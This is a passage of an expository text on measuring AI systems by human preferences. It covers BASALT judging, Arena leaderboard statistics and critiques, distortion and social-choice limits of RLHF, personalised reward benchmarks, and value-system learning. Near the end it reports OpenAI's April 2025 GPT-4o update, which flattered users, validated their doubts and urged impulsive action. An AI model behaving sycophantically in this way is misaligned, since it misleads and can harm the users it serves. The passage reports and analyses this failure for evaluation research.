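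GoUp reached 57% on the scale that Atari researchers use, where random play scores 0% and people score 100%. This score depends on how often judges preferred one video to another, so it doesn't mean that GoUp completed 57% of the work.

The ratings are also weak evidence of which team's method learned best from people. GoUp trained programs to recognise caves, animals and flat ground, but its engineers hand-coded the routines for building pillars, walls and doors. KAIROS, which had changed its approach since 2021, fitted a reward model to people's choices between videos and finished no better than the baseline. KABasalt, another team that tried reward modelling, averaged −0.38. The organisers wanted to encourage learning from human feedback, so they gave KAIROS and KABasalt research prizes.

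In the 2021 competition, the team NotYourRL ran into the problem described in the previous section. Its reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task, but training the agent on it produced no visible improvement, and the team left it out of its entry. The team had generated the preferences automatically, ranking human clips above the agent's and the agent's above random ones. Those distinctions may have been too easy to teach the agent much about the task.

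### Getting consistent judgments

In 2021 a small group of contractors judged the videos, and 80% of their answers were draws. For 2022 the organisers hired 65 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each had a long record of accepted work, had passed a test of basic Minecraft knowledge, and had to explain every choice in writing. The organisers checked the explanations for copied or irrelevant text and threw out 417 answers, leaving 3,049. They found the explanations very helpful for spotting careless work and recommend them for future competitions.

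The share of draws fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task. Better judging may be only part of the reason, because the agents had also improved in ways that made them easier to tell apart.

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from the same team, contains the judgments and nearly 14,000 recordings of people doing the tasks. Judges also answered more specific questions, such as which player chose a better place for the waterfall, bringing the total to 27,905 answers. GoUp created waterfalls almost as reliably as people did, but judges preferred people's locations and pictures, so a test of whether the waterfall existed would have missed most of the difference.

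The specific questions also provide a check on the judges. An agent that acts at random should do badly on all of them except the one about harming the village, because an agent that accomplishes little is also unlikely to do much harm. If it does well on the others, something is wrong with the judging.

### Why BASALT didn't become a running scale

Scores from the two competitions can't be compared, just as ratings from two separate pools of chess players can't. BEDD gets around this by fixing the test worlds and keeping the videos of 17 players, including the two humans, so a researcher can have judges compare a new agent with old ones.

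Human judges have to be paid. The 2022 evaluation cost $14,849, or about $4.87 for each usable judgment. Seventeen players form 136 pairs, so the 3,049 judgments amount to fewer than six per pair on each task. That is enough to rank the players roughly, since TrueSkill combines evidence across pairs. But at the same price and rate of draws, measuring one pair's win rate to within 3 percentage points would cost about $8,300, while a chess tester can get the same precision with only computer time.

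Slow judging also made it hard for teams to improve during the competition. The public leaderboard in 2021 had so few judgments that its order was completely different from the final one. Milani and colleagues planned little upkeep and no new data after 2022, so BASALT produced two sets of results and an archive, whereas the Swedish chess testers kept adding games for nearly forty years. Milani and colleagues also warned that researchers might tune their agents to the published tasks.

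### Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids paying judges by having its users vote for free. Each user submits a request and votes on the answers of two unnamed models. By 21 August 2026, the text leaderboard had more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026). Arena rates the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, and publishes an interval for each rating and a range of possible ranks for each model.

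The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the standings for 23 to 29 November 2026. These are some of the top ten on the text leaderboard:

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 |
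| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

The intervals are about as wide as the sample sizes imply. For 4,255 votes, the formula above gives plus or minus 10.4 points. Carbon and Argon are 7 points apart, less than the uncertainty in the difference, so the votes don't show which is better. Carbon's 26-point lead over the tenth-place system is probably real, but users would choose Carbon's answer over that system's only about 54% of the time.

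Ratings can also stay fairly steady as votes accumulate. In mid-October, IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Argon at 1525 ± 9 with 4,892 votes. Six weeks and about 24,000 votes later, its rating had moved by 5 points, within the original margin of ±9.

Arena can also adjust ratings for style. The adjustment adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the log-odds of a vote for A become:

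r_A − r_B + w × (style of A − style of B)

Style means measurable features such as length, headings and lists. The fit estimates the style weight w together with the ratings. Suppose being twice as long as the competing answer raises an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.1, or about 17 Elo points. If a model leads by 21 points and its answers are always twice as long as its competitors', its adjusted lead is about 4 points.

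Such an adjustment seems worthwhile, given how well length alone predicted the votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations. But because it is a statistical correction and not an experiment, it may remove credit for some real quality when a longer answer wins by containing more of what the user needed. It also can't correct for features that nobody measured, such as flattery.

### Private tests and unequal data

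*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the best-known criticism of Arena, found that Arena let some developers, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many versions of a model privately. Arena didn't require the developers to publish every result. The paper reports that one developer tested 27 private versions before a release.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. If each score has an interval of plus or minus 10 points, its standard error is about 5. The highest of 27 such scores is on average about 10 points too high (two standard errors), compared with 3 points for the higher of two. With only 1,070 votes per version, the bias from 27 versions is about 21 points. Fresh votes on the chosen version would remove this bias.

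They wouldn't remove the advantage of choosing a version that really does suit Arena's voters. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which puzzled users because the model didn't seem that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on Arena may have been slightly different from the public one, "optimized for conversationality". If so, the votes may have measured that version accurately, but they didn't measure the public one.

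The second complaint is that developers of proprietary models receive most of the Arena data, 61.4% by the critics' estimate. Training on such data can raise a model's rank significantly. According to Simon Willison's weblog, some of the critics had submitted an open model, Aya Expanse, and noticed that Arena showed it less often than proprietary ones. This gave them a stake in the outcome as well as a reason to examine Arena closely.

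In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed some of the claims and said it planned improvements. It said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience, and that the largest laboratories often have several of the best models. It also said it had helped Meta with private testing, as it had helped many other developers.

These replies address favouritism better than bias in the scores. Even if every developer can test privately, one that tests 27 versions gains more than one that tests two. Showing a model more often mainly narrows the interval around its score, provided that the Bradley–Terry model fits. But the votes are also training data, so even a policy that treats every good model alike gives more of that data to developers with several good models. Smith, Ermis and colleagues, who are among the critics, say in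 their conference slides that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if it is done right.

### When a few votes decide the order

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can be enough to change which models rank highest. It calls the top k places robust at level α if removing a share α of the votes can never change which models occupy them. There are too many possible subsets to try, so the method uses an approximation to find the votes with the most influence on a closely rated pair of models, removes them, refits the ratings and checks whether the order has changed.

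For example, if one model beats another by 5,004 votes to 4,996, removing nine of its wins, less than 0.1% of the votes, puts it behind. If it wins 53% of 1,070 votes, it falls behind only after losing 65 wins, about 6% of the votes. The published intervals already show the first case as a tie, so the finding matters little to readers who use them. It matters more to readers who look only at which model is first, because a few careless or dishonest votes could change that.

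### DualEval: rating the questions as well

Arena's ratings treat every vote alike, although some requests reveal much more about the models than others. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, borrow a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the questions together. Four of the nine authors work at Arena. The probability that a model succeeds on a question is:

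p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its sharpness, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. One programming problem, about moving stones between bags, has a difficulty of 0.36 and a sharpness of 72.7, and 5 of 18 models solved it. The formula gives a model of ability 0.30 a 1% chance of solving it and a model of ability 0.40 a 95% chance. On a much easier problem, which all 18 models solved, it gives both a chance of more than 99.9%, so that problem doesn't help tell them apart.

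For requests without a correct answer, the probability that people prefer model i's answer to model j's is 1/(1 + e^(−γ(p_i − p_j))), where p_i and p_j are the models' success probabilities and γ is another fitted number, usually near 4. If p_i is 0.8 and p_j is 0.5, people should prefer model i's answer about 77% of the time. When both answers score very badly, the method counts a failure for both models, which an ordinary comparison can't record.

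DualEval derives its preference data from a reward model's scores rather than direct votes. The reward model, trained on more than five million human comparisons, scored the answers, and DualEval converted the gaps between scores into preferences. On test pairs with a clear human winner, the reward model matched people's choices 74% of the time for programming, 88% for maths, 72% for specialist knowledge and 74% for everyday requests, based on 120 to 376 pairs per category.

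DualEval is useful for choosing questions. In the three subjects that also had correct answers, rankings based on only the most informative 10% of questions had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking. Having correct answers made the ranking less dependent on the reward model. When the researchers switched to a public reward model, the old and new rankings had correlations between 0.84 and 0.99 in those subjects, but only 0.25 for everyday requests, which had no correct answers to fix the scale.

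Li and colleagues also ranked the 18 models by correct answers alone and compared this ranking with Arena's public leaderboards, which use real votes. The correlation was 0.76 for programming, 0.68 for maths and 0.70 for specialist knowledge. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users. Correlations this high would be surprising if the leaderboards measured only persuasiveness. But the match is far from perfect, and people don't always choose the models that answer correctly most often.

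DualEval's single ability score hides that difference. A model that is often right but unpleasant to read can get the same score as one that reads well but is wrong more often. Someone who wants to know why people prefer a model can learn more from the two separate rankings than from the combined score.

### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

An Arena rating depends on who votes and what they ask, unlike a chess rating. On the public leaderboards that Li and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 ranked 4th for maths and 29th for programming, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked 28th and 11th. If more mathematicians joined the site and some programmers left, GPT-5.5 would gain on Sonnet 4.6 even if neither model changed. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the web development leaderboard in late November, came eighth on the text leaderboard, although the two leaderboards used different settings of the model.

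Changes in voters and their requests can also make ratings hard to compare over time. Chess testers could rerun an old program under the same rules and get the same play. Arena can keep an old model available, but its voters may now ask harder questions or expect better answers. The old model's rating could then fall relative to those of newer models both because the newer models are better and because the new requests suit them better.

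These ratings are also limited by what voters can distinguish. If both answers to a simple question are correct and clear, the better model can win more than half the votes only by style. Chess ratings have no such limit, because judging a checkmate takes no skill. The top ten models on the text leaderboard span only 26 points, compared with 77 for web development, where users can see and try what each model has built. Voters may be better able to tell good work from bad there, or the models may differ more.

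Judges may give too much weight to something unimportant. Shah, Wild and colleagues, who organised BASALT, didn't see this as a major problem for the competition, because participants should be trying to satisfy the judges, whatever the organisers care about. This is reasonable for awarding a prize, but less so for measuring preference learning, where the judges' choices need to reflect what people want.

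### Separating ability, charm and understanding

A system can gain rating points because it does the work better, gives more pleasing answers, or is better at working out what the user wanted. Testers can't tell these causes apart from the votes alone, but they can vary one condition at a time and see how the system's lead over others changes.

To measure ability separately, the tester mixes tasks with checkable answers into the ordinary requests. In 2026 Arena added a factual accuracy measure, which extracts and checks the claims in answers, to be read alongside the preference ratings. If a system leads in votes but makes no fewer factual errors than its competitors, factual accuracy doesn't explain its lead.

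An experiment measures the effect of style more convincingly than a statistical adjustment does. An editor rewrites both systems' answers to the same length and format without changing the content, and new judges compare them. If a system leads by 40 points with the original answers and by 10 with the edited ones, presentation accounts for about 30 points of that lead, provided the editor hasn't lost anything that mattered.

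Measuring how well a system understands what users want takes a different experiment. Users write requests as they normally would, then separately write down everything they want from the answer. Both systems answer the short request and the full one. If system A leads by 50 points on the short requests and by 20 on the full ones, the other 30 plausibly come from working out what users left unsaid. Measuring that difference to within 15 points takes about 4,100 decisive comparisons for each version of the request. Some users discover what they want only when they see an answer, so even the full request may be incomplete.

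The tester can also show the answers to people who didn't write the request. Good writing should appeal to them about as much as to the person who asked. If A leads by 50 points among the people who asked but only by 10 among strangers, A has probably learned something about what those particular users wanted.

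## Scoring a system when people want different things

Suppose a developer has to choose one answer, A or B, for 100 people. Sixty of them value A at 1.0 and B at 0.9. The other forty value A at 0 and B at 1.0. A wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model that scores A higher would count as correct on a test set of majority labels. But A's average value is only 0.60, while B's is 0.94, because the majority prefers A only slightly and the minority gets nothing from it.

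### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by dividing the highest average value any policy could reach by the average value of the trained policy. In the example, the ratio is 0.94/0.60, or about 1.57. A training method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations, so it describes the worst case and doesn't predict the ratio for a typical population.

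The example assumes that people always pick the answer they value more, but Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that everyone has the same consistency β. People with weak preferences then make more errors, so error rates give information about how strong preferences are. With β at 5, the forty pick B 99% of the time, while the sixty pick A only 62% of the time. A then wins just 38% of comparisons, and a reward model correctly scores B higher. A wins a majority only if β is above about 16. We can therefore learn least about how strong people's preferences are when they answer most consistently.

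Errors don't always solve the problem. Keep β at 5, and suppose about 20% of people value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The few reliable votes for X cancel the many unreliable votes against it, so X wins half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. X is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08. If each person makes only one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes X, however many people take part. From cases like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

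(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This limit is 1.08 for a β of 1, about 2.5 for a β of 5 and 5.0 for a β of 10.

Standard training, which uses one reward model for everyone, does worse. Without a constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point, the worst-case distortion of standard training is at least about twice the limit when β is large, but it never exceeds the square of the limit. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

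The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy can make distortion much worse. Suppose 97% of people value answer Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, and the other 3% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z, but the starting policy almost never gives Z, and the penalty prevents it from learning to. With β at 5, Y beats Z 3.6% of the time and X beats Z 3.2% of the time, so the reward model scores Y above X. The policy therefore learns to give Y, which has an average value of 0.03, instead of X, which has an average value of 0.19. People would choose X over Y 71% of the time, but very few of the comparisons are between those two answers. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with β.

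Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure. It uses the win rates directly, without a reward model, to search for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. Its distortion never exceeds the limit above. It would still choose A in the opening example if people made no errors, because its only information is A's 60% win rate.

The analysis also applies to leaderboards such as Arena, whose voters have different needs. The top-ranked system could be worth less to the average user than a lower-ranked one, though the proof shows only that this is possible.

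### When no rating fits

People's preferences can also form a cycle that no ratings fit, like the one among three chess players. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers as follows:

- a, b, c
- b, c, a
- c, a, b

Two of the three groups prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The fitted ratings are again equal, so they predict a 50% split on each pair, when 67% of people actually prefer the majority's choice.

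*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why the ratings come out equal. If there are unlimited comparisons and each answer can be given any score, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn competitor. Here a beats b two times in three and loses to c two times in three, so its Borda score is 50%, and b and c also score 50%. Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate.

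Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, shows that changing the formula can't remove every difficulty. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, which concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective one. Arrow asked that such a rule:

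- work for every possible combination of individual rankings
- produce a complete ranking with no cycles
- decide between two options using only people's preferences between those two
- rank one option above another whenever everyone does.

The only rules that satisfy all four conditions follow one person's preferences whatever everyone else wants. Majority voting on each pair breaks the second condition, as happened with the three groups. Borda scores never produce a cycle, but they break the third condition.

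An example from Conitzer and colleagues has 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three respectable voting rules produce three different winners from the same votes. Borda's rule gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority in the cycle (A over B), which makes B the winner.

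Removing A from the ballot moves B above C in the Borda ranking, since voters prefer B to C by 13 to 10. The order changes even though no voter has changed their mind about B or C. Similarly, adding an answer to a comparison pool, or a system to a leaderboard, can reverse the order of two others.

Near-duplicates, which language models often produce, can also have this effect. If someone adds a reworded copy of c to the three answers in the cycle, b has two opponents that it usually beats and a has two that it usually loses to. The Borda scores become 56% for b, 50% for c and its copy, and 44% for a. The copy has put b first, though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat stability under near-duplicates as a basic test of a reward-learning method.

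A reward model can even violate the condition about unanimous preferences if it can't represent everything people care about. Suppose it can score answers only by length, and people compare three pairs of answers with the same difference in length. Everyone prefers the longer answer in two pairs and the shorter answer in the third. The best-fitting model predicts a 67% chance that the longer answer is preferred in each pair, which contradicts the unanimous judgment in the third.

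### Three scores for the same people

A tester can avoid some of these problems by not combining everyone's preferences into a single ranking. Three common alternatives are to score the system against each individual, against the distribution of a group's answers, or by whether it represents each group or view. The best system can differ depending on the method. The table applies these three methods and average value to the 100 people from the start of this section.

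| Policy | People who get the answer they prefer | Distance from the 60/40 split | Value to the worse-off group | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B for everyone | 40% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| A or B at random, 60% and 40% of the time | 52% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
| Each person's own preference | 100% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Of the policies that don't depend on who is asking, giving everyone B is best for both average value and the worse-off group. It does worst on the other two scores. The random policy reproduces the split perfectly, but most of the time it gives the forty an answer that is useless to them.

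### Scoring against each individual

To score a system against individuals, the tester computes its accuracy on each person's choices separately and then averages over people:

individual score = average over people of (choices predicted correctly / choices made)

Averaging the accuracy for each person counts everyone equally, however many choices they supplied. If a model correctly predicts 81 of one person's 90 choices and 5 of another's 10, its pooled accuracy is 86%, but the average of its accuracies for the two people (90% and 50%) is 70%.

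*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models prefer the answer that suits a particular user. It has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's criteria, from 1 to 5. Depending on the subject, the answers that covered the points averaged 4.84 to 4.93, and those that avoided them averaged 1.44 to 1.49.

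The most accurate reward model scored 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Larger models weren't consistently better. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter version scored lower than its 7-billion-parameter version on all three subjects.

It is less clear what these scores measure. The most accurate model was Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the answers. In the main test, Ma and colleagues didn't give the reward models any information about the user, because developers don't usually train reward models to use it. A score of 76% without that information can't come from understanding a particular person. Ma and colleagues attribute it partly to an overlap between what one user wants and what everyone wants. The rejected answers were also slightly worse on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, so a model could pass some items by recognising which answer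 was better in general.

Adding the user's earlier questions to the input lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate program first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. Reward models that received the true list were almost always right. The difficulty is therefore mostly in inferring what a person wants from their history, not in recognising an answer that provides it. A tester could measure this more directly by comparing accuracy with the user's own history and with a stranger's. If the two are equal, the model isn't using the history to understand the user.

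Ma and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a small policy with PPO. Another language model judged the results against each user's list. They compared their benchmark with two personalised test sets, one from Chatbot Arena and one from PRISM, a dataset of individual people's feedback on language models.

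| Test set | Rank correlation with best-of-16 results | Rank correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, personalised | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, personalised | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Personalized RewardBench does best, and its lead is wider on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 are weak, though Ma and colleagues call the correlation strong. With only six reward models, correlations between random rankings have a standard deviation of 0.45. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six can change the correlation by up to 0.29, more than the gap between 0.09 and 0.26. The team reports narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, but testing more questions can't make up for having so few reward models. Developers who use this benchmark to choose a reward model for personalisation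 still need to test the policies as well.

### Scoring against a group's distribution

For some questions the aim is to know how opinion is divided, for example when a company uses a language model to predict survey responses. The tester then compares the model's probabilities with the shares of people who gave each answer. The simplest measure is total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over answers of |model's probability − group's share|

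Total variation distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the model puts all its probability on answers nobody gave. It doesn't account for how far apart the answers are, which matters for questions with an ordered scale. Suppose 40% of a group agree with a statement, 20% are neutral and 40% disagree. One model predicts 20% agree, 60% neutral and 20% disagree, and another predicts 80% agree, 20% neutral and 0% disagree. Both have a total variation distance of 0.4, even though the second predicts that nobody disagrees.

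The Wasserstein distance separates them by measuring how much probability has to move and how far. Correcting the first model's prediction means moving 0.2 one step in each direction, for a total of 0.4. Correcting the second means moving 0.4 two steps, for a total of 0.8. Dividing each total by 2, the number of steps between the ends of the scale, and subtracting the result from 1 gives scores of 0.8 and 0.6. OpinionQA, an early benchmark from 2023, compared language models' answers to US opinion-poll questions with those of different groups of Americans.

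Testing a model against a small group of people makes it look less accurate than it is. If 60% of a large population would say yes and the tester asks 50 of them, the share in the sample will typically be off by five or six percentage points. A model that predicts exactly 60% will appear to be wrong by that much. The tester can estimate this sampling error by splitting the respondents in two and measuring the difference between the halves, but the result will be too high because both halves contain sampling error.

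Distributional scoring is impossible if the data record only which answer won. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace people's individual choices with the majority's before fitting a reward model. A 60/40 split then looks the same as a unanimous vote. The fitted model also ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, instead of by their Borda scores.

The score is a good measure of how accurately a model predicts the distribution of views in a population, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model gives people what they want. The random policy in the table predicts the distribution well and still serves people badly.

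### Scoring by who is represented

On a disputed question, a single response can present several views. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using multi-winner voting rules, which choose a small set of options that together reflect what voters want. Suppose 60 people accept either of two similar answers, and the other 40 accept only a third. Choosing the two most popular answers satisfies only the first 60 people. Replacing one of those answers with the third satisfies all 100.

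A tester can score such a response in three steps:

1. Survey people to find the main views and how many hold each.
2. Decide which views an answer should include.
3. Have people who hold each view judge whether the response states it fairly.

If four views have 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% support, a response that fairly states the two largest represents 75% of people but only half the views. Reporting both figures is useful because the first rewards leaving out small minorities and the second gives a view held by 10% the same weight as one held by 45%. A survey can show how many people believe something false, but someone has to judge whether a response should present that belief as reasonable.

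When a system gives each person only one answer, representation means how well the system serves each group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) computes distortion separately for each group, by dividing the value the group's members would get from the best single policy for that group by the value they get from the system.

They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For each person, the learner saw one simulated comparison and which groups the person belonged to, but never the ratings. One of the six overlapping groups included everyone, and the others were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Every policy, including each group's best one, was limited in how far it could move from serving the four coffees equally often.

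| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| A policy that takes the person's groups into account | 1.08 |
| The four coffees equally often, with no learning | 1.12 |
| The same learning method without group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

With Nash learning, the worst-served group got about 78% (1/1.28) of the value its best policy would have provided. Both methods that learned one policy for everyone raised average value but made several groups worse off than if the coffees had come at random, so measuring only the average would have missed the harm to those groups.

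Overlapping groups make learning harder, because a retired coffee expert belongs to two groups but can receive only one policy. Learning a separate policy for every combination of groups would split the data too finely, as 20 groups have over a million combinations. Brodkey and colleagues keep one policy per group, give each person a weighted mixture of their groups' policies, and update those policies after each comparison. They prove that the distortion for every group approaches the limit found by Gölz and colleagues, or 1 if the group's members share a favourite that the policy is allowed to choose. The error for each group depends on how many comparisons come from that group, so reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 5% of users takes about 20 times as many comparisons in total as it does for the whole population.

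The team calls the study exploratory. They simulated the comparisons from the ratings and chose the groups by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data. In a second study, a language model playing 16 personas, rather than people, rated answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The results were similar (1.07 with group information and 1.36 for Nash learning).

### Learning a society's value systems

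Testers usually choose the groups in advance, by age or gender for example, but people with similar values may not share any of these characteristics. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, find groups from the choices themselves. They describe a society by a few value systems, each a set of weights on the same values, and assign every person to one. Two scores measure the result:

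- Representativeness is the individual score above, using the value system assigned to each person.
- Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar value systems disagree.

More value systems can represent people better, but some will then be nearly the same, which lowers conciseness.

The researchers used data from 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. Representativeness was 80.7% with one value system for everyone, 81.5% with two and 84.5% with three. With three, about 262 travellers were in a group that cared mostly about comfort, 88 in one that cared mostly about time and 38 in one that cared mostly about cost. Business trips made up 23% of the time group and 9% of the whole sample. The program wasn't given the purpose of the trips, so this is some evidence that the groups are real.

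The names of the values are less reliable. The researchers built the value labels from features of the routes, and counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. When a route was better on only one of these, the program could rate either route as more comfortable. With a single value system, it put nearly all the weight on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it exploited this freedom. A high weight on "comfort" may therefore partly reflect other things that travellers wanted.

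Adding groups also raises representativeness when there are no real groups to find. Suppose travellers made all nine of their route choices by tossing a coin, and a tester assigned each traveller to whichever of two opposite value systems fitted their choices better. The average fit would be 64%, rather than the 50% expected by chance. The tester can avoid this by using some of each person's choices to assign them to a group and measuring fit only on the rest.

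Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, scored held-out comparisons in this way and extended the method to sequences of actions. The program also trains a policy for each group and asks for new comparisons of what the policies do. In a simulated fire, with 15 artificial firefighters, it compared as follows with the team's earlier method and with an existing one that also asks for new comparisons:

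| Method | Representativeness | Largest loss from using the learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, fixed comparisons | 0.915 | 46.7 |
| Existing method, new comparisons | 0.922 | 1.2 |
| New method, new comparisons | 0.968 | 0.2 |

The loss is the largest amount that any set of value weights gives up compared with the best known policies. The first two methods represented the firefighters' preferences about equally well, but the policies trained on fixed comparisons were useless. A value system, like an ordinary reward model, can predict a group's choices and still be unsafe to optimise. In a driving simulation with three values, representativeness was 0.908 for the new method and 0.890 for the existing one. Both tests used artificial agents whose preferences followed fixed weights, so neither shows how well the method would work on people.

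### Whose preferences count, and how much

For the Swiss travellers, two value systems did best on the team's combined index of the two scores, but the team chose three because two represented people little better than one. No score can settle how many value systems to use or how much weight each person or group receives.

The opening example counts everyone equally. With other weights, A wins by votes if the first group has more than half the weight, but wins by average value only if that group has more than 91%. Averaging also assumes that a value of 1.0 means the same for everyone. If the forty have only a tenth as much at stake, so that B is worth 0.1 to them on the first group's scale, A averages 0.60 and B 0.58. Testers can't learn how much the forty have at stake from comparisons, because the forty would prefer B either way.

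Someone must also decide who takes part. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect, a group that may include small children and animals, who would need others to speak for them. Since developers can't ask everyone, they could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint representatives. So far, developers have mostly recruited judges through online job markets and similar firms, and those judges may differ from the people the system will affect. Smart and colleagues found that most papers on value alignment didn't say whose values the system should follow.

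A tester should at least report who the judges were, how they were recruited and what weight each group received. The report should give every group's size and score next to the average, and list any views the tester left out and why. It should also show whether the ranking of systems changes under other plausible weights. If system 1 leads with equal weight per person and system 2 leads with equal weight per group, the ranking depends on the weights, and naming one winner would hide that. If the tester also publishes each person's answers, with their consent and without their names, readers can calculate the ranking with the weights they prefer.

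## What to use when people's approval is a poor guide

Readers can learn whose approval a score represents from a description of the judges, but not whether the system deserved that approval. Someone who rates an answer seconds after reading it may not know that it contains a factual error or praises a bad plan. Approval can then rise while quality falls, and adding judges or weighting them more fairly will not reveal the problem.

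### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please or agree with the user sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

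The update had gone through several checks before release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

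When its users' reactions conflicted with a few testers' impressions, OpenAI followed the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together had made the model more sycophantic. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Because training and testing both relied partly on the same kind of quick reaction, the test was poorly suited to catching what the training had got wrong.

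OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

OpenAI wrote these accounts of its own mistake, and they give no figures for how much approval rose or how often the model agreed with false claims. They are good evidence that a bad model can pass approval-based checks, but weaker evidence about which change was responsible, since OpenAI didn't publish a test of each change's contribution to the final model.

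### How training amplifies agreement

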